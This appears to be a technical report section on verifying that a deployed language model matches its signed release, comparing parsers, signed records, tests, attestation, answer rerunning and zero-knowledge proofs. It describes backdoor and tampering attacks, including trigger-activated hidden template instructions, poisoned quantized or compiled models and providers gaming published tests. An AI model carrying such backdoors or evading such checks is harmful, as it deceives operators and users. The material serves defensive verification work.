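A signature protects only the bytes b, but every answer also depends on the parser P, the settings s, the runtime R and the environment e. Publishers and operators can extend the protection to these other parts in several ways, which differ in what they cover and whom the user has to trust.

| Measure | What it fixes or checks | Whom the user has to trust |
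|---|---|---|
| strict parser | rules out some readings of b, so P matters less | the parser's developers |
| check inside the loader | b, in the same copy that P reads | the signer and the loader's developers |
| combined release record | b, P, s, R and part of e | the operator who signs it and the machine that enforces it |
| signed tests | the joint effect of all five, on a few inputs | whoever wrote the tests |
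| attestation by a TEE | b, P, s, R and the measured part of e | the hardware's maker and whoever approves the measurements |
| rerunning sampled answers | b, s and R, and sometimes e | the verifier, who needs the weights |
| zero-knowledge proof | the weights and arithmetic behind one answer | the proof system and its software |

### Strict parsers

A strict parser stops with an error if a file has more than one plausible reading. PyPI's rules for ZIP archives work this way, but they list particular faults, and an attacker may find one that isn't on the list. A round trip is more general. The program parses the file, writes the result back out under fixed rules for order and spacing, and accepts the file only if the new bytes equal the old ones. If W is the writer, the test is

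W(P(b)) = b

If a configuration file names its activation function twice, first as `relu` and then as `silu`, a parser that keeps the last value writes back only the `silu` entry, and one that keeps the first writes back only the `relu` entry. Both results are shorter than the original, so both programs reject the file. Comparing the rewritten file with the original also catches leading spaces and fields that the parser ignores. It would miss a ZIP archive inside a declared safetensors tensor, because the writer would copy those bytes unchanged.

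The check takes little time because headers are small. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li et al., 2025) reports parsing the header of a 3.72 GB model with 81 tensors in 0.3 milliseconds. Compatibility is a bigger problem. Different tools write harmless files with different spacing, and a strict parser would reject many of them, much as Hugging Face's ban on empty tensors blocked legitimate files. Publishers can avoid most of this trouble by rewriting a file in the standard form just before signing it.

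Two strict programs can still read the same file differently if it leaves out a convention. One may fill a matrix by rows and the other by columns, or they may choose different defaults for a missing setting.

### Checking the bytes inside the loader

A loader can close the gap between the signature check and the load by checking the same copy of the bytes that it parses. CryptoTensors, an extension of safetensors designed by researchers at Huawei and two Chinese universities, builds such a check into the file format. The format's main purpose is to keep weights secret, but it also detects changes.

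The program that saves the file encrypts each tensor with its own random key. The encryption method also produces a tag, a short value that stops matching if anyone alters the encrypted data. The tags go into the header, which stays readable, and the publisher signs the header. The loader then works as follows:

1. It looks in the header for a field describing the keys. If there is none, it treats the file as ordinary safetensors.
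2. It fetches the signer's public key from the place that the header names.
3. It rebuilds the header without the signature and checks the signature against it.
4. It checks the publisher's policy, which may demand a report from protected hardware.
5. It fetches the master key, from a file or a key server, and decrypts each tensor when the program first asks for it.

Loading takes much longer. For Qwen3-8B, loading time rose from 4.6 to 25.6 seconds in Transformers and from 1.7 to 27.1 seconds in vLLM, though text generation speed hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues put the average slowdown in vLLM at about 8 times, but their measurements for six models range from 6 to 20 times and average 13. Decryption took only about 14% of the loading time for a typical large tensor. Copying data took most of the rest, so a better implementation could be considerably faster.

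The design has weaknesses for a user who mainly wants to detect tampering. An attacker can replace the file with plain safetensors, which the loader accepts (step 1), or sign a new file whose header points to the attacker's own key (step 2). The operator therefore has to make the loader refuse unsigned files and accept only certain signers, just as OMS users have to name the signer they expect.

Zhu and colleagues suggest encrypting only the sensitive tensors to save time, but the header they describe has tags only for encrypted tensors, so somebody could apparently change the others without invalidating the signature. The format also doesn't protect the tokenizer, `config.json` or the chat template, which are in separate files.

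### One signed record for the whole release

An operator's manifest can cover every file in the model folder. A release record also includes the programs, which the operator can identify by the digest of a container image. The image holds the loader, the runtime and their math libraries, so one digest covers P, R and much of e.

Suppose a company runs a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-8B as a customer-support chatbot. Its record might look like this (the digests and version numbers are invented):

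```
{
  "release":   "support-bot 7",
  "source":    {"qwen3-8b, full precision": "88ab…30"},
  "model":     {"qwen3-8b-q4_k_m.gguf": "9e41…b7"},
  "settings":  {"chat_template.jinja": "e5f4…90",
                "launch.json": "20ac…6d"},
  "container": "71bd…08",
  "host":      {"gpu": "one A100", "driver": "version 12"},
  "tests":     {"tests.json": "c3f0…12"}
}
```

The company first confirms where the full-precision weights came from. It then quantizes them itself, reviews the template, builds the container, runs its tests and signs the record. On each server, a small launcher checks the signature, hashes the files, compares the container's digest and starts the program with only the options in `launch.json`.

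Hashing adds almost no time if the launcher does it during the download. The administrative work is a larger burden, because every security update to the container needs another round of tests and a new signature. An operator who finds this tedious may be tempted to sign without testing.

A container doesn't include the graphics driver or the chip, so the record lists them separately, and the launcher has to check which ones the host machine has. Some runtimes also compile or tune their kernels at startup, so two servers with the same image can do the arithmetic differently. Anyone who fully controls a server can bypass the launcher, so the record is better for protecting the company's own systems than for reassuring a customer elsewhere.

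### Signed tests with expected answers

Matching digests can't reveal that a loader misreads an unambiguous file. For that, a publisher can sign a set of test inputs together with the outputs it obtained and a tolerance τ. The user's program passes if its output y′ is close enough to the expected output y:

|y′ − y| ≤ τ

Even a very small test can expose a difference between programs. When one program filled the two-by-two matrix by rows and another filled it by columns, the same input gave (2, 3) and (2, 1), which differ by more than any sensible tolerance. The choice of input matters, though. A one-token prompt, for example, can't show that a program rotates the wrong pairs of numbers in a Llama-style model.

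For a language model, comparing next-token scores is better than comparing the finished text, since a near tie between two tokens can change everything that follows. The publisher can run the tests on every supported combination of software and hardware and set τ just above the largest difference between correct results. *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) does something similar for hardware benchmarks, linking each number by hash to the observation behind it and calibrating the tolerance on the device itself. In repeat measurements on other graphics cards, some numerical properties carried over but speeds did not, so a publisher should expect to need separate limits for some kinds of test.

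Online services often return only text. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) identifies models by asking questions with one-token answers, such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100", and comparing how often each answer appears. When the samples came from the same providers, two samples of one model were more alike than samples of two different models 97.1% of the time. This fell to 88.0% when the reference came from another provider. With random sampling turned off, answers were fully repeatable in 90.4% of cases within a provider but 84.5% across providers. A test that required identical text would therefore reject some services that run the right model.

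*Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) assumes that the model is known and identifies the system running it from small numerical differences that show up in the model's text. A customer might be able to use this method to notice that a provider had changed its software.

Tests can be as short as Patodiya's check of GGUF files, but they cover only the inputs somebody thought to include, so a model whose backdoor has a secret trigger will pass. A dishonest provider could also recognize published tests and send those requests to the correct model, which is a reason to keep some tests private.

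### Attestation from a running server

A customer can't hash the files on somebody else's server, but a TEE can report on them. For a server that runs entirely inside protected hardware, the exchange could go like this:

1. The customer sends a random number.
2. A program inside the TEE, which the hardware measured at startup, supplies the digests of the model, template and settings that it loaded.
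3. The hardware signs a report containing its measurement of the program, those digests, the random number and a public key created inside the TEE.
4. The customer checks the report against the hardware maker's certificate and the release record, then encrypts questions with that public key.

The random number stops the operator from reusing an old report. The key stops the operator from showing a report from one machine and answering questions on another, because only the program inside the TEE can read the questions.

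Attestation covers more of the path from the signed file to the running model than any other measure here, provided the program hashes everything it loads. If the program accepts a template through an option whose input it doesn't hash, the attestation report will be accurate but incomplete. The GPU also has to be part of the protected system. Researchers have measured the overhead of training in Intel's TEEs, but those results don't show what the overhead would be on a busy server. The usual exclusions for physical and side-channel attacks also apply.

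Publishers can also use attestation to control who runs their weights. A CryptoTensors policy can make the key server withhold the master key until it receives an acceptable hardware report. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, which has a similar aim and comes from the company OPAQUE. The manifest's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of reports from real chips, so it doesn't yet show that hardware can enforce the rules.

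### Rerunning a sample of answers

A verifier who has the weights can check a provider's answers by rerunning some of them, but the results can differ even when the provider is honest, because machines round differently. The TOPLOC method (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares only the numbers that rounding changes least.

While the model generates text, the provider records the 128 largest values, with their positions, from the output of the model's last internal layer at every 32nd token. It stores them as the coefficients of a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes. Storing the full layer for every token would take about 1,000 times as much space. The verifier then runs the finished text through its own copy of the model in one pass, which is much faster than generating it token by token, and compares the results. With bfloat16 numbers, the check fails if more than 38 of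 the 128 exponents differ, or if the fractions of the remaining numbers differ too much.

| Comparison | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| same model, with different GPUs or attention kernels | at most 28 |
| same model, with a hidden instruction added to the prompt | at least 67 |
| different model | at least 125 |

The wide gap between the first row and the others explains why Ong and colleagues report 100% accuracy. Recording added 0.26 milliseconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, and a check took 81 milliseconds.

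The changes they tested were fairly large, though. They acknowledge that slight fine-tuning and minor prompt edits are much harder to detect, and that 8-bit arithmetic differs from bfloat16 by only a small margin. The method would also accept answers from a provider that had a cheap model write the text and used the correct model only to produce the records.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025) used TOPLOC while training a reasoning model with text generated on computers that the model's developers didn't control. Checking the text was up to 100 times as fast as generating it. Verifiers could check just a random sample of answers, because contributors didn't know which ones would be checked and lost their reward if they failed the check.

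Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, aims for an exact match instead. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has in mind agreements between rival countries to restrain AI development, where a small permitted error could hide unreported computation. Unmodified copies of vLLM and Transformers gave identical bits on NVIDIA GPUs when these conditions stayed the same:

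- the type of GPU
- the exact weights, in the quantized form in use
- the way several GPUs divide the model among them
- the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels
- the number of requests in the batch at each step

The provider only has to record these facts, not switch to slower deterministic kernels, and recording the batch size adds one number per step. Some integer-quantized models did not give repeatable results, because their kernels add partial sums in whatever order they finish. Repeatability isn't guaranteed elsewhere either. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports that 4 of 20 repeated GPU runs produced different tokens, and does not identify the kernel responsible.

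A verifier doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor. For one attention block of Qwen3-4B with a 4,000-token input, all 71 million intermediate values matched the GPU's. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) likewise exactly reproduced the matrix multiplications of three generations of NVIDIA GPUs. Most leading models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, and Cankaya's program doesn't yet handle them.

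If a provider falsifies a share p of its answers and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.1% and k = 3,200, the chance of catching at least one falsified answer is 96%. But Cankaya's 3,200 answers come from 50 batches of 64. If the provider falsified whole batches, the sample would behave more like 50 independent checks, and the chance would be about 5%. The paper's estimate of the processors needed also looks optimistic. It says tens to hundreds would be enough, but its upper figure is 275 before a tenfold allowance for imitating the GPU, which raises the total to nearly 3,000.

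### Proofs that need no weights

A provider that keeps its weights secret can't let outsiders rerun the model to check its answers. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this problem but requires a lot of computation. According to Ong and colleagues, the earlier system zkLLM took 986 seconds to prove one step of a 13-billion-parameter model and 803 seconds to verify it. At that rate, an answer of 2,000 tokens would take about 23 days to prove.

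*Seal, Then Sample* reduces the work by checking a random sample of the model's layers. It covers models from GPT-2 up to 70 billion parameters. In one run, the provider needed 5.4 hours to register the model and another 13.9 hours for a single inference. The model was presumably very large, because loading it took 387 GB of memory. The verifier needed only 46.3 seconds on an ordinary processor, without the weights. Sampling can miss a false layer, as it can with superblocks or training segments.

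These proof systems calculate with whole numbers, so the provider first has to convert the model, and the proof then applies to the converted copy. To connect the proof to the signed floating-point file, a user needs evidence that the provider converted the model faithfully, as with a quantized model. Proving each answer takes hours, so these proofs might suit an occasional audit but not a chatbot.

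### Four changes to one deployment

We can now test the support chatbot's release record against four changes. In the first three, an attacker can alter files on their way to the servers but can't change the launcher or forge the company's signature. In the fourth, an engineer makes a routine update.

| Change | Release record | Signed tests | Rerunning sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| swapped chat template | catches it | miss it without the trigger | catches it if the sample includes the trigger |
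| ambiguous archive | can miss it | depends on which file the attacker altered | depends on which file the attacker altered |
| substituted quantized file | catches it | catch a broken file, but may miss a backdoor | an exact match catches it if it affects a sampled answer |
| changed compiler | catches it if the compiler or its output is in the container | depends on the tolerance | an exact match can catch it, but TOPLOC probably accepts it |

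**Swapped template.** The attacker adds a hidden instruction that appears only when a customer uses a certain phrase. The launcher computes the template's digest, finds that it isn't e5f4…90, and refuses to start. The developer's signature on the original weights would still be valid. Without the launcher, a verifier could detect the instruction by rebuilding the prompt from the customer's message and the approved template, but would miss it if they accepted the prompt supplied by the server.

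**Ambiguous archive.** The company sends the files to its servers in a ZIP archive, and the attacker puts both the original and the altered template in it under the same name. The launcher unpacks the archive with a ZIP reader that extracts the original, so every digest matches. The server then unpacks the archive with a different reader, which extracts the altered template. A strict ZIP reader would reject the duplicate name, and hashing the template as the server loads it would also reveal the change. The company could instead add the archive's own digest to the record, or unpack the archive once and have both programs use the same protected folder.

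Suppose an attacker substitutes another Q4_K_M copy of Qwen3-8B that has a valid signature from a volunteer. The launcher rejects it because its digest is not 9e41…b7, whereas a launcher that accepted any valid signature would load it. The record doesn't protect against a swap made before the company signed it. To detect that swap, the company would have to quantize the source weights again and compare the files, so the record also identifies the source. Signed tests would catch a file as defective as Ollama's Qwen copies but probably not one with a few altered weights.

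**Changed compiler.** The engineer rebuilds the server program with a newer version of CUDA, NVIDIA's package of compilers and mathematical libraries. The model files stay the same, but the container's digest changes, so the launcher waits for a new record. The update deserves a review because it can change the model's internal values. Cankaya found that those of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model changed by 1% to 5% between CUDA 11.8 and 12.1, but did not change between 12.8 and 12.9. The differences arose because CUDA's library chose different kernels, not because of a compiler error.

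The company then runs its signed tests on the rebuilt program to see whether the answers are still within tolerance. If the server compiles its kernels at startup with software outside the container, the container's digest won't reveal an update to that software, so the record must list it too. Ordinary tests wouldn't find a backdoor that compilation activates, like the one Chen and colleagues built, so any security evaluation should also use the compiled model.

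### Provenance before behavior

Microsoft and NVIDIA put identification first in their joint guidance for companies that run open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Scovetta (2026) announced the guidance on October 16 in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports that the guidance sorts the risks into five categories and 30 narrower types, and warns that companies may have to supply protections that an online model's provider would normally handle.

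The paper advises companies to "establish provenance before behavior", using a signature to confirm that the file they received is the one the developer published. Its reason is that no "volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." If a model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk. This is more practical than banning unsigned models, since so few publishers sign theirs.

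Recent attacks support checking the file before testing the model's behavior. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to put a backdoor in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which then leaked a project's passwords and keys when given a trigger. Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor in another model by changing about 0.02% of its parameters. A company could run thousands of ordinary tests on either model without using the trigger. Comparing the file with the developer's signed original would reveal the change immediately.

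*Why SBOMs, signing, and provenance still don't tell you if software is safe*, an opinion article in Help Net Security, argues that security programs treat an approved origin as the final decision on whether to trust software, although signed software can be malicious and a legitimate build can produce something harmful. It recommends that companies examine what software can do before they run it and check whether they have authorized that behavior.

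The objection is correct about signatures. If ProjectDiscovery had been the original developer of its altered model, it could have signed the file, and every provenance check would have succeeded. But testers still need to identify the file, because a test result applies only to the artifact tested. If a laboratory finds that a model refuses dangerous requests, a company with a file of the same name can rely on that result only if its file's digest matches the tested file's. Even then, a different template or runtime may change the outcome. Egashira and colleagues' models wrote safe code at full precision and insecure code after quantization, so testing the full-precision copy would not have shown how the quantized copy behaved.

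Microsoft and NVIDIA's guidance calls for filters, access limits, human oversight and continued monitoring after deployment, in addition to signing. On December 1, 2026, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools it developed with Microsoft and other partners to test models and reduce the risks found. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, a public leaderboard, already uses the two companies' list of risks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. A company could apply a leaderboard score to its own copy of a model only if the score came with the digests of the tested files and the template, settings and software used in the test.
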